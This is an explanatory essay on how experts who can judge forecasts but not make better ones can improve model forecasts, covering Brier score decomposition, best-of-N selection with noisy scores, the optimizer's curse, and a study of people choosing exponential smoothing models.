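# Using experts who can judge forecasts but not make better ones

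## What it means to judge a forecast without being able to make one

A retail planner who checks a computer's sales forecasts is an example of an expert who can judge forecasts but not make good ones. Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 units will sell on Thursday. The planner knows that the warehouse can ship at most 600 units a day, so that forecast cannot come true. But the planner's own forecasts for every product on each of the next thirty days would probably be worse than the model's. *Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a planner whose warehouse has limited capacity to introduce a method for such experts, who score a model's forecasts and never have to write one.

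Comparisons between experts and formulas go back at least to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. Reviewing the work that followed, Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study in which expert judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same codable information. That condition matters because the planner knows things about the warehouse that the model's data leave out. It is still an open question whether people like the planner can improve a model's forecasts, and how to ask them.

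### Forecasts and their errors

A point forecast is a single estimate of a future value, such as sales of 420 units on Thursday. A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as a 30% chance that sales exceed 500. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) notes that anyone can turn a probability forecast into a point forecast by taking its mean or median, and that point forecasts are easier to get from experts.

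For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

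For quantities such as daily sales, many researchers use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides a forecast's average error by the average error, on past data, of a naive method such as repeating the last observed value. If the naive method missed by 20 units a day and the forecast misses by 15, the MASE is 0.75.

The models range from simple statistical formulas to time-series foundation models, which are large systems that a developer trains once on many kinds of data and that users then apply to new series without refitting. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed while someone tries to improve its output. Its default forecast is the one it gives with no expert involved, usually its median. A candidate forecast is one of several shown to the expert, such as a path from the low end of the model's range or the default with some changes.

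### A perfect judge could also forecast

A good enough judge of forecasts can also make them by search. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a paper on grading AI systems' answers, describes the crudest way to do this, which is to draw a possible answer at random, ask the judge whether it is correct, and repeat until the judge says yes. The search takes longer when correct answers are rarer. If one in a thousand possible answers is correct, it takes a thousand draws on average.

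This blind version is hopeless for forecasts, because thirty daily sales figures, each at one of a hundred levels, make 10^60 possible paths. But someone who can rank any two paths provides far more information than someone who can only say yes or no. Suppose the planner could always tell which of two paths has the lower expected error, given everything that anyone could know today, and suppose a path's error is the sum of its daily errors. The planner could then start with any path, hold twenty-nine of the days fixed, and judge which of two neighbouring values is better for the remaining day. Each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining levels, so seven are enough to find the best value for that day. After about 210 comparisons for all thirty days, the planner would have the best forecast anyone could make.

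Nobody expects this to work with a real planner, so real planners cannot be rankers of that kind. Their scores (a score being the expert's verdict on a candidate before the outcome is known) must fall short somewhere:

- They are noisy. A planner who has to choose between 410 and 411 units for a Tuesday is guessing, and may guess differently an hour later.
- They are coarse. A rating of "plausible" covers a huge number of paths, some much more accurate than others.
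- They are partial. The warehouse cap rules out every value above 600 and gives no help in choosing between 300 and 500.
- They are costly. Le and colleagues build their method around a query budget, a fixed limit on how many candidates the expert will score.

An expert may therefore be good at judging some differences between forecasts and useless at judging others. Producing a forecast can even be easier than judging one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* makes the general point that where many answers are acceptable, finding one of them may take less skill than deciding the borderline cases. A planner might easily name a reasonable figure for Tuesday but be unable to rank ten reasonable figures by accuracy.

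*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the gap between making and judging. A system has this gap if, for some N, the output it ranks highest among N of its own has higher average quality than a single output. The paper tested this with small language models that wrote short stories. Each model compared its own stories in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. When a stronger AI model judged quality, the chosen stories beat single stories more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N.

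The same definition fits a forecasting model that draws the candidates and a person who picks one, but it is too lenient there because it compares the pick with an average draw. A forecasting model's default is its median, and the middle of a distribution is usually a much better point forecast than a random draw from it. (If the model's distribution is right, a random draw has twice the expected squared error of the mean.) An expert could therefore choose well among random draws and still pick a forecast less accurate than the model's default. This problem does not arise with stories, which have no median.

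### What the expert has that the model lacks

The planner's warehouse is one of many facts that are missing from the data. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) reviews 47 empirical studies and describes three situations in which experts know such facts: a recent event has not yet affected the series, a past event will not happen again, or something is coming that has never happened before. For example, a company may decide to phase out a product by withdrawing all its marketing support. The sales history doesn't reflect the decision, but anyone who knows about it can tell that an upward forecast is wrong, without necessarily knowing how fast sales will fall.

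Their review also warns that such people, a product manager for example, may take a rise in sales as the start of lasting growth but dismiss an equal fall as temporary. In laboratory studies, additional information sometimes made forecasts less accurate, and in some of them confidence rose while accuracy fell. So inside knowledge does not guarantee good judgment, even about the events it concerns.

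Some people can also see that a forecast has the wrong shape without knowing anything about the product. If a series jumps to a new level, a standard method may be slow to follow, but a person looking at the graph sees the jump at once. The evidence Armstrong and Collopy collected on this is mixed. In one study by Thomas Willemain, people's adjustments made forecasts of artificial series more accurate. In another, on 24 series from a forecasting competition, the adjustments didn't help. Nada Sanders found some gains on simulated series with little noise, especially where the history contained a sudden step. Adjusting a forecast is not quite the same as judging candidate forecasts, but both require recognizing the pattern.

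Judging a forecast by its shape can also mislead. Daily sales fluctuate, but a good median forecast of them is often smooth because nobody can predict the individual jumps. A planner may think the smooth line looks wrong. A jagged forecast looks more like real sales but will usually have a larger error, because its jumps fall on the wrong days. Scoring forecasts for realism may therefore be a different task from scoring them for expected accuracy.

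Then there are experts who have the relevant knowledge and lose it when they turn it into numbers.

### Good sorting with bad numbers

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate what a probability forecaster knows from the numbers the forecaster attaches to it. The forecaster sorts cases into bins, one for each stated probability, and labels each bin with that probability. The Brier score is the sum of a refinement term, which measures the sorting, and a calibration term, which measures the labels. The refinement term is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins, so it is low when the cases in each bin turn out alike. The calibration term is the average squared difference between each bin's label and how often the event happened in that bin. Both averages weight each bin by its number of cases.

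Brier score = refinement term + calibration term

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a calibration term of zero. Discrimination is the ability to separate the cases where the event will happen from those where it won't, regardless of how accurate the stated probabilities are. Good discrimination gives a low refinement term.

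Foster and Hart illustrate the difference between calibration and sorting with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, since it rains on half of those days, and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one is also calibrated and has a Brier score of zero. Suppose a third forecaster says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains after the 75% and never after the 25%, but still sorts rainy days from dry ones perfectly. The resulting Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the forecaster who always says 50%.

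An expert's probabilities can also be so inaccurate that they completely hide how well the expert sorts cases. For example, an expert might give half the cases a probability of 90% and the other half 50%, when the event actually happens in 60% of the first half and 10% of the second. The event then happens in 35% of all cases.

| Forecast | First half | Second half | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
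| Expert's stated probabilities | 90% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Base rate for every case | 35% | 35% | 0.2275 |
| Observed frequency in each half | 60% | 10% | 0.165 |

In the first row, the squared error for the first half is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 in 60% of cases and 0.9² = 0.81 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.33. In the second half it is 0.25 in every case, so the overall mean is 0.29. By the usual test, this expert does worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

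But the calibration term accounts for 0.125 of the expert's Brier score of 0.29, and it comes entirely from the labels. If we keep the expert's sorting but replace 90% with 60% and 50% with 10%, the score drops to 0.165, well below the base rate's 0.2275. The expert could tell the more likely cases from the less likely ones, so asking which of two cases was more likely would have captured that knowledge without the miscalibrated probabilities.

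The corrections in the table rely on hindsight, because nobody knows the observed frequencies in advance. Correcting new forecasts requires a record of the expert's earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Foster and Hart prove that a simple rule using only past cases can make the correction as forecasts come in. Without such a record, a user who sees a forecast of 90% cannot know that events the expert rates at 90% happen 60% of the time.

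### Picking the right cues and combining them badly

Psychologists had found something similar long before. Dawes explained the defeats of expert judgment by saying that people, experts especially, "are much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it." They know which signs to look for and whether each makes an outcome more or less likely, but they are poor at weighing many signs together.

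Dawes's clearest case comes from a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlations between the overall ratings and survival time were all close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. But a regression, a formula that fits a weight to each feature, did predict survival from the same doctors' codings.

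This is a worse failure than the one in the table. The imaginary expert sorts the cases well but labels them badly, so relabelling them is enough. The doctors' overall ratings hardly sorted the patients, so no relabelling could have fixed them. The doctors' knowledge was in their separate codings, and to use it a researcher had to ask for those codings and combine them with a formula. The right remedy for a given expert depends on where the information gets lost, and you can't tell that from the accuracy of the expert's final numbers.

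Part of the loss comes from inconsistency. Dawes describes studies in which researchers fitted a linear formula to an expert's past judgments and then used it in place of the expert. The formula usually beat the expert, even though it was fitted without any information about the true outcomes. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test results to tell neurosis from psychosis, and 26 of them did worse than their own formulas. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's policy but removes the day-to-day variation in how the expert applies it. Later research has not overturned the general finding. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) describe it as a robust result that, in choosing employees and students, combining information by formula works as well as or better than combining it in one's head.

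None of this work settles the planner's case, because it compared experts and formulas that had the same information. It does suggest not asking the planner to redo the part that the model does better. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two ways of using people's judgment. People can give their own forecast, which becomes an input to the algorithm, or they can say how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for information that they have and it doesn't use. To give their own forecast, they must work through the public data again, which adds random error. The paper proves that with such error, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, and that the two methods do equally well for a perfectly consistent person. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory.

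People may do badly at combining an algorithm's forecast with what they know themselves. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to average their own number with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have anything to add. If the algorithm forecasts 1,000 units and the warehouse can ship only 600, a planner who always splits the difference would answer 800, which is still too many to ship. On an ordinary day, when the planner has nothing to add, the same habit moves a good forecast halfway towards a worse one.

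### What an expert can do, and what the result has to beat

There are at least six jobs to give a person whose judgment is better than their forecasts:

- choosing one forecast from several candidates, or one model from several;
- scoring candidates with a rating, a number or a preference, so that a program can search for a better one;
- adjusting the model's number directly, which forecasters call judgmental adjustment;
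- settling a dispute, when two models disagree or one model is unsure;
- criticising the reasoning behind a forecast, so that its maker can revise it;
- comparing pairs of forecasts, to supply data for training a model.

An expert who adjusts a forecast still has to produce a number, with all the difficulties that involves. An expert who chooses among forecasts only has to compare them, but the result can't be better than the best candidate. An expert who criticizes a forecast can point out a fact that none of the candidates reflects, and someone else then has to work out how much that fact should change the forecast.

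Whatever job the expert is given, the result has to be more accurate than the model's forecast alone, which an organisation considering expert review already has at no extra cost. Beating the expert alone is easy when the expert is the weaker forecaster, because using the model's forecast instead would do it. The harder standard is complementarity, which means that the expert and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

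Whether the imaginary expert can improve on a model's forecasts depends on the model. Suppose a calibrated model splits the same cases into two halves, with event rates of 50% and 20%, which gives it a Brier score of 0.205. Suppose also that the expert's sorting divides the model's 50% half into equal groups with rates of 80% and 20%, and its 20% half into equal groups with rates of 40% and 0%. A forecast that uses both splits scores 0.14, better than the model alone or the expert's corrected forecasts, which score 0.165. The expert's sorting has then cut the model's error by almost a third, even though the expert's own numbers scored 0.29. If the model had instead split the cases exactly as the expert does, it would score 0.165 alone, and the expert's sorting could not lower that.

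## How accurate an expert's scores must be to help

An expert's scores can be quite inaccurate and still help select a better forecast than a model's default. The amount of error that can be tolerated depends on the number of candidate forecasts and on how much better the default is than a typical candidate. A simple mathematical model illustrates this relationship, but its numbers are not estimates for real experts.

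### The gain from picking the top score

Suppose a planner scores N candidate forecasts of one product's sales, and a program keeps the candidate with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection. A candidate's quality is how accurate it turns out to be, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The planner's scores go on the same kind of scale. If quality and score are jointly normal with correlation r, then

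quality = r × score + noise

where the noise is independent of the score. A perfect judge has r = 1, and someone who scores at random has r = 0.

The program looks only at the scores, so the winner's noise is zero on average, and what remains is r times the winner's score. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32. So

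expected quality of the winner = r × expected highest of N draws

With eight candidates and r = 0.5, the winner is on average 0.71 standard deviations better than the average candidate. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the formula, and their simulations matched it to within about 0.01 standard deviations. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, express the same result as a fraction: a judge with r = 0.5 gets half the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would get. Extra candidates can make up for a weaker judge, but an expert with r = 0.5 needs 32 candidates to do as well as a perfect judge with four.

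The calculation so far compares the winner with the average candidate, but the organisation already has the default. If the default is g standard deviations of candidate quality better than the average candidate, selection beats it only when r times the expected highest draw is greater than g.

| Candidates | Expected highest draw | r needed if g = 0.25 | r needed if g = 0.5 | r needed if g = 1 |
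| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | impossible |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

With a lead of 0.5, an expert needs a nearly perfect correlation to break even when choosing between two candidates, but a correlation of only 0.24 when choosing among 32.

### Good and poor candidates

The lead g combines the average error of the candidates with how much they differ. Suppose the default misses by 15 units a day and the planner scores eight candidates with r = 0.5.

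| Candidates | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | g | r needed | Expected error of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good and varied | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 13.2 |
| Good but nearly alike | 15.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 15.1 |
| Poor | 23 | 4 | 2 | impossible | 20.2 |
| Poor but very varied | 23 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 15.9 |

The planner is equally skilled in every row but beats the default only in the first. In the second row the candidates are better on average, but they are so alike that even a perfect judge would cut the error by only 0.2 units. In the third, the best of the eight candidates is usually still worse than the default.

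A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a very good one, but someone still has to find it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on AI-generated videos of 192 physical scenes. Going from four candidates to 16 raised the quality of the best video by 9.2 points on the benchmark's scale, but the automatic scores they tried did not reliably identify that video.

### Where the default's lead comes from

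The average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The mean forecast therefore beats their average score by exactly the variance. Suppose one forecast gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the average forecast, and a single forecast can still beat the mean, as the 80% forecast does here.

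This lead can be small. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that forecasts world events, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, while the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and their median 0.1138. The identity above implies that the system's forecasts of the same question typically lay only six or seven percentage points from their mean.

It can also be very large, especially for long forecasts. Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, explains why the mean of a set of climate models often has an error about 30% smaller than a single model's. If the models and the truth are long lists of numbers drawn from the same distribution, the truth and any single model are about the same distance from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The mean of the models lies near the centre, so a single model's error is about √2 times the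 mean's.

The planner's thirty-day forecast is a list of numbers too. If the days are independent and the model's distribution is right, a random path has about twice the squared error of the default. Over a month, each path's lucky and unlucky days largely cancel, so the paths all have similar squared errors. The standard deviation of those errors is only about 45% of the default's squared error, which makes g about 2.2.

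That is more than the 2.07 a perfect judge could expect from 32 candidates. Someone who already knew the sales figures, and picked the closest of 32 random paths, would on average still do slightly worse than the default. Le and colleagues ran into this problem: picking among random samples lost to the median even though their simulated expert scored each sample against the true outcome. Real sales on neighbouring days are related, which reduces the lead. If thirty days vary as freely as six independent ones, g falls to about 1. (Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, puts the effective number of dimensions of most climate data at around 25 to 100.)

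A program can avoid much of this noise by offering the planner a low, a middle and a high path from the model's range.

### Scores that repeat what the model knows

An expert's scores can have a high correlation with accuracy without adding anything. Suppose the planner knows nothing beyond the sales history and gives higher scores to paths nearer the middle of the model's range. In the thirty-day example, those scores have a correlation of about 0.58 with accuracy, because paths far from the middle tend to be worse. But the path that would score highest is the middle itself, which is already the default, so this planner can't improve on the default however many candidates there are.

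Taken literally, the selection formula gives a different answer, because it predicts that with thousands of candidates the winner would eventually beat the default. That prediction fails because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, which have no upper limit, while there is a limit to how close a path can get to the middle. So r has to come at least partly from things the model has missed. A planner who knows about the 600-unit warehouse cap will prefer the low paths when the model expects 1,000, but a planner who has only read the same sales history will choose something near 1,000 and make the same mistake as the model.

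Combining forecasts helps little when they share the same errors, as disease forecasters have seen. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) describes a combined forecast whose error was 0.66 times that of a naive method, compared with 0.67 times for the best single model in it. The models fell into a few families, and correlations within a family were often above 0.95. An expert trained on the same data and methods as a model may also make similar errors.

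### A taste for realistic forecasts

A planner who marks down smooth forecasts for looking wrong is probably not unusual. The forecasting textbook chapter *Human judgment* says that people tend to think a series of forecasts should look like the demands they observe. But *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) proves that, when the future is uncertain, any single forecast whose values are as spread out as the real ones has a larger mean squared error than the best forecast.

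A calculation based on *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows how much a forecast's error can increase when it varies as much as reality. In this example, a quantity and its forecast both average zero and have a correlation of 0.5. The quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has a standard deviation of s, so the mean squared error is 1 + s² − s. The error is lowest, at 0.75, when the forecast varies half as much as reality (s = 0.5). A forecast that varies as much as reality has an error of 1, no better than predicting zero every time. The reason is known in weather forecasting as the double penalty, because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both there and where the storm occurred.

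In the thirty-day example, the scores of a planner who prefers jagged paths to smooth ones would have a correlation of about −0.58 with accuracy. Choosing from a longer list would then make the planner's pick worse.

Resemblance to the past can still be a good guide sometimes. *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* reports that choosing statistical models whose forecasts resemble the actual values can improve accuracy. This may be because, when comparing whole models, resemblance can show whether a forecast has the right trend or seasonal pattern, which is predictable, unlike daily jumps. Some users also need a realistic path more than a small average error, for example to see how high a peak in demand might go. The smooth default is a poor forecast for them, and quality in the formula should measure something other than squared error.

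### Ties and coarse ratings

A planner may be willing to say only that a forecast is plausible or implausible. Suppose the planner calls the better half of the candidates plausible and never puts one in the wrong half. The program must then choose at random among the plausible ones, so its pick averages at most 0.80 standard deviations above the average candidate, however long the list. If the same planner gave finer scores, the pick from 32 candidates would average 2.07. A stricter standard would also help, since the pick from 32 would average about 1.7 if the planner called only the best tenth plausible.

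*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect of ties with an AI judge instead of a person. The judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall. Picking the answer with the top score captured 21% of the gain a perfect judge would have achieved, less than the 27% that the formula gives for r = 0.27.

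The same mistake is easy to make with planners. A planner who knows which products are hard to forecast may give scores that track accuracy well across the catalogue but still be unable to choose between two forecasts for one product. The r in the formula is the correlation between scores and accuracy among candidate forecasts for the same case.

Asking for direct comparisons recovered some of the lost information. When Landesberg's judge had to choose between two answers, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. But comparing every pair takes more judgments than scoring each answer, since four candidates make six pairs. In a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

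### The optimizer's curse

Even when selection works, the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased but has an error whose standard deviation is 1. The analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85 even though the option is worth zero. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that the analyst happened to overestimate.

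The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction puts it at 0.54, not 0.22, for options with true values one unit apart, even though the analyst chooses the best option 73% of the time.

In the selection model, the winner's average score is the expected highest draw, and its average quality is r times that. With 32 candidates and r = 0.3, the winner's score averages 2.07 and its quality averages 0.62. If the default has a lead of 0.5, anyone who took the score at face value would expect the winner to improve on the default by 1.57, but the improvement is only 0.12 on average.

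The remedy is to shrink the score before acting on it. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, and more strongly when the estimates are noisy. Here that means multiplying the winning score by r and replacing the default only if the result is greater than g. With r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the top score has to be at least 1.67, so an expert with eight candidates would keep the default about two times in three. Always taking the winner would make the forecasts worse, since the average winning score of 1.42 shrinks to 0.43, which is less than g. Taking it only when its shrunken score is greater than g makes them slightly better. The organisation needs past scores and outcomes to estimate r and g.

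### When more candidates make the pick worse

In the normal model, a longer list never hurts as long as r is positive. But it can hurt if a flaw in the scoring gives a few bad candidates high scores. Suppose the planner's scores have r = 0.5 on ordinary candidates, but one candidate in 200 gets a top score by mistake, for example because it copies last December's peak into the wrong month. Suppose also that these candidates are two standard deviations worse than average.

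| Candidates | Chance that the list contains a flawed one | Expected quality of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4% | 0.60 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 200 | 63% | −0.76 |

The pick improves as the list grows to about 16 candidates and then gets worse, because a long list almost always includes a candidate that the planner badly overrates. This overrating hardly matters with eight candidates, so a small trial would probably miss it.

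Reddy M and Karmakar produced this pattern with short computer programs. A crude automatic judge picked among candidate programs using only their surface features. The researchers measured quality as the share of eight test cases that the chosen program got right. That share was 0.08 with one candidate, peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Picks by a judge that ran the programs reached 0.83. In a second, richer set of programs, the quality of the crude judge's picks levelled off, so a decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows in theory that quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

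*The random analyst* (2026) finds that a large enough search can amplify even a tiny correlation between the score and the error of the reported estimate. One defence is to mark down unusual candidates, whose scores are the least trustworthy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this with AI-written answers, and its picks kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those of ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. Another defence is to check on past cases whether the highest scores still go with high quality, which *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes as a test of when to stop adding candidates.

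These dangers are greater when a program builds new candidates than when it offers a fixed list. A list limits both the gain and the damage. Le and colleagues found that a list of paths from the model's range gave little further gain beyond about 16 paths. A search uses the early scores to make new candidates, for example by varying the best path so far and asking the planner to score the variations. It can reach a forecast that the model would never have proposed, such as one that stops at 600 units every day. But most random changes to a good forecast make it worse, so the current best path starts each round with a lead over its variations, which the planner's scores must overcome. Mistakes can also build up over the rounds. A planner who slightly overrates high December sales would choose a rather high path from a list, but in a search the same preference could push December higher in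 every round.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared searches steered by an AI judge's scores with plain repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems. In one setting, the steered search was more than 20% ahead with one sample but about 5% behind with 32. A steered search can drop a promising line of reasoning early because the judge scores it too low, while each repeated attempt has another chance of finding it.

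## Choosing among the forecasts of fixed statistical models

Most of the leading forecasting programs let a person make the final choice from a short list of statistical models. Because the list is short and the models are fixed, a flawed score can't misdirect a search. But the software can also choose automatically, so asking a person is worthwhile only if it improves the forecasts. In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (2018), Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of how well people choose.

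### Four models and an automatic rival

The four models on their list all belong to the exponential smoothing family, which companies use more than any other. The simplest one keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and moves it part of the way towards each new figure:

new level = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.2, the old level is 400 and the latest sales are 500, the new level is 420. The model then forecasts 420 for every future month. The second model adds a seasonal pattern, the third adds a trend that gradually flattens, and the fourth adds both.

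The automatic method for comparison was Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which selects the model that best fits the past data after a penalty for each extra parameter.

The researchers used 32 monthly series from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest with 3,003 real series. They fitted the models to five years of each series and kept the sixth year to measure accuracy. They picked the series by hand so that AIC chose the most accurate of the four models half the time. Across all 1,428 monthly series in the competition, AIC did so only 36% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice, so the sample probably makes AIC look more accurate than it is.

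The 693 people who completed the task included 487 students and 90 forecasting practitioners. They did not know where the data came from, and the researchers promised £50 to anyone who finished in the top 20. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group of 341 looked through four plotted forecasts for each series and picked one. The other 352 ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw seasonality, and the program drew the forecast of the matching model. This second group also had extra plots for spotting trends and seasonality, which may explain part of its advantage.

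### People against AIC

Besides MASE, the researchers used two percentage measures. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average miss as a percentage of the actual value. In the mean percentage error, misses in opposite directions cancel, and a negative figure means the forecasts were too high on average.

| How the model was chosen | Mean percentage error | MAPE | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
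| At random | −2.91% | 24.52% | 1.104 |
| By AIC | −5.93% | 24.59% | 0.971 |
| By a person picking a forecast | −1.52% | 23.48% | 1.031 |
| By a person answering the two questions | −2.45% | 23.30% | 0.982 |

Both groups beat AIC on the percentage measures. On MASE, the people who answered the questions did about as well as AIC, and those who picked a forecast did worse.

The percentage measures probably make AIC look worse than it was. A sales forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but it can be any percentage too high, so MAPE penalizes a method more if it tends to forecast too high, as AIC did here. On MAPE, AIC did no better than a random pick. MASE doesn't have this bias, and on that measure AIC beat a random pick by 0.133. The people who picked a forecast beat a random pick by 0.073 and those who answered the questions beat it by 0.122, so neither group matched AIC.

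People in both groups chose the worst of the four models less often than AIC did. This is a strength, but it shouldn't be counted separately from the MASE results, because MASE already includes the size of every forecast error.

The kinds of model that people and AIC chose suggest where each went wrong. The rows below are sums of the shares that Petropoulos and colleagues report for the four models.

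| | Models with a trend | Models with seasonality | Flat line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate in the sixth year | 44% | 44% | 34% |
| Chosen by AIC | 22% | 47% | 47% |
| Picked from the plotted forecasts | 49% | 65% | 17% |
| Chosen through the two questions | 54% | 57% | 18% |

AIC chose a trend half as often as a trend was the best choice. People came closer on trends, but they chose seasonal models too often, especially when picking from plotted forecasts. They also chose the flat line about half as often as they should have. A flat line looks least like real sales, so this may reflect the same preference for realistic-looking forecasts that leads planners to mark down smooth ones. With the two questions, people chose seasonal models less often, but still too often.

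### Why the questions helped

Asking about components splits one hard judgment into two easier ones. Petropoulos and colleagues expected this to help because, in a 1990 study by Robert Edmundson, people who estimated the level, trend and seasonality of a series separately made better forecasts than people who forecast it directly. Someone answering the questions also only has to decide whether a pattern in the history is real and will last, rather than which of four lines the future will follow.

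The benefit over picking a forecast was 0.0496 in MASE (standard error 0.0042), which was larger than the typical difference in skill between participants (standard deviation 0.0314). Differences between series explained 82% of the variation in errors, and differences between people explained only 0.3%. Whether a participant was a practitioner or a student made too little difference to keep in the statistical model, although practitioners had a significantly better MASE in one separate comparison of those who answered the questions.

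An organisation would therefore struggle to find its best judges with a test of this length. Percentage scores ranged from 32% to 83% (a participant earned three points for choosing the best model, two for the second best and one for the third), but the paper's variance estimates imply that about two-thirds of the variance in people's average MASE over 32 series was due to luck. Changing the question was a more reliable way to improve the choices than looking for better judges.

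### Averaging the person's choice with AIC's

The researchers also averaged the forecast from each person's chosen model with the forecast from the model AIC chose, following the 50-50 rule that Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch proposed in 1990. The average had a lower MASE than AIC alone for 90% of participants and a lower MAPE for 99%. Averaging also limited the errors of poor judges. Among the people who answered the questions, individual MASE ranged from 0.882 to 1.196 before averaging and from 0.864 to 1 afterwards.

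The pair beat both the typical person and the algorithm, but this may not show complementarity, because averaging two reasonable forecasts usually reduces error whoever chose them. The paper also includes averages that don't need a person.

| Combined forecast | MAPE | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's choice and AIC's choice | 22.93% | 0.930 |
| AIC's first and second choices | 23.12% | 0.921 |
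| All four models, weighted by AIC | 23.39% | 0.931 |
| All four models, weighted equally | 21.96% | 0.985 |
| Votes of five people who answered the questions | 21.68% | 0.903 |

On MASE, averaging AIC's top-ranked model with its second-ranked model did slightly better than averaging it with the model the person chose. On MAPE, an equal average of all four models beat the average of the person's and AIC's choices by almost a percentage point. So most, and perhaps all, of the gain from the 50-50 rule came from averaging. The 90% figure means that most of these participants improved on AIC for these 32 series. The series differed much more than the people did, so the result for another 32 series could be quite different.

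The evidence for human judgment is stronger when several people's choices are combined. The researchers gave each model a weight equal to its share of a group's votes, so a model with three votes out of five got 60% of the weight. They drew 1,000 random groups of each size up to 25. On all three measures, at least three-quarters of the pairs beat AIC, and groups of five almost always did. There was no further gain beyond about 20 people.

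Averaging contributes to this result too, but it can't explain all of it. A very large group voting at random would give each model about a quarter of the weight, which is the equal average, with a MASE of 0.985. Five people who answered the questions got 0.903, so their votes contained information about which models were better. Their MASE was 0.018, or about 2%, lower than that of the best average that needs no person, which is a small lead for a test on 32 hand-picked series.

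Using only the model with the most votes gave less accurate forecasts than the weighted average. These forecasts also varied a lot from group to group, even when the groups were large, but they still beat AIC on average. If two of a company's five planners disagree with the other three, the company should probably still count their votes in a weighted average.

### Does the forecast look like the past?

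AIC and a person looking at a graph use different evidence. AIC depends on how well a model would have predicted each past month from the months before it, not on the twelve-month forecast the company wants. *fETSmcs* (2022), a paper on automatic selection, notes that a model chosen for its one-step errors may not forecast well over longer periods.

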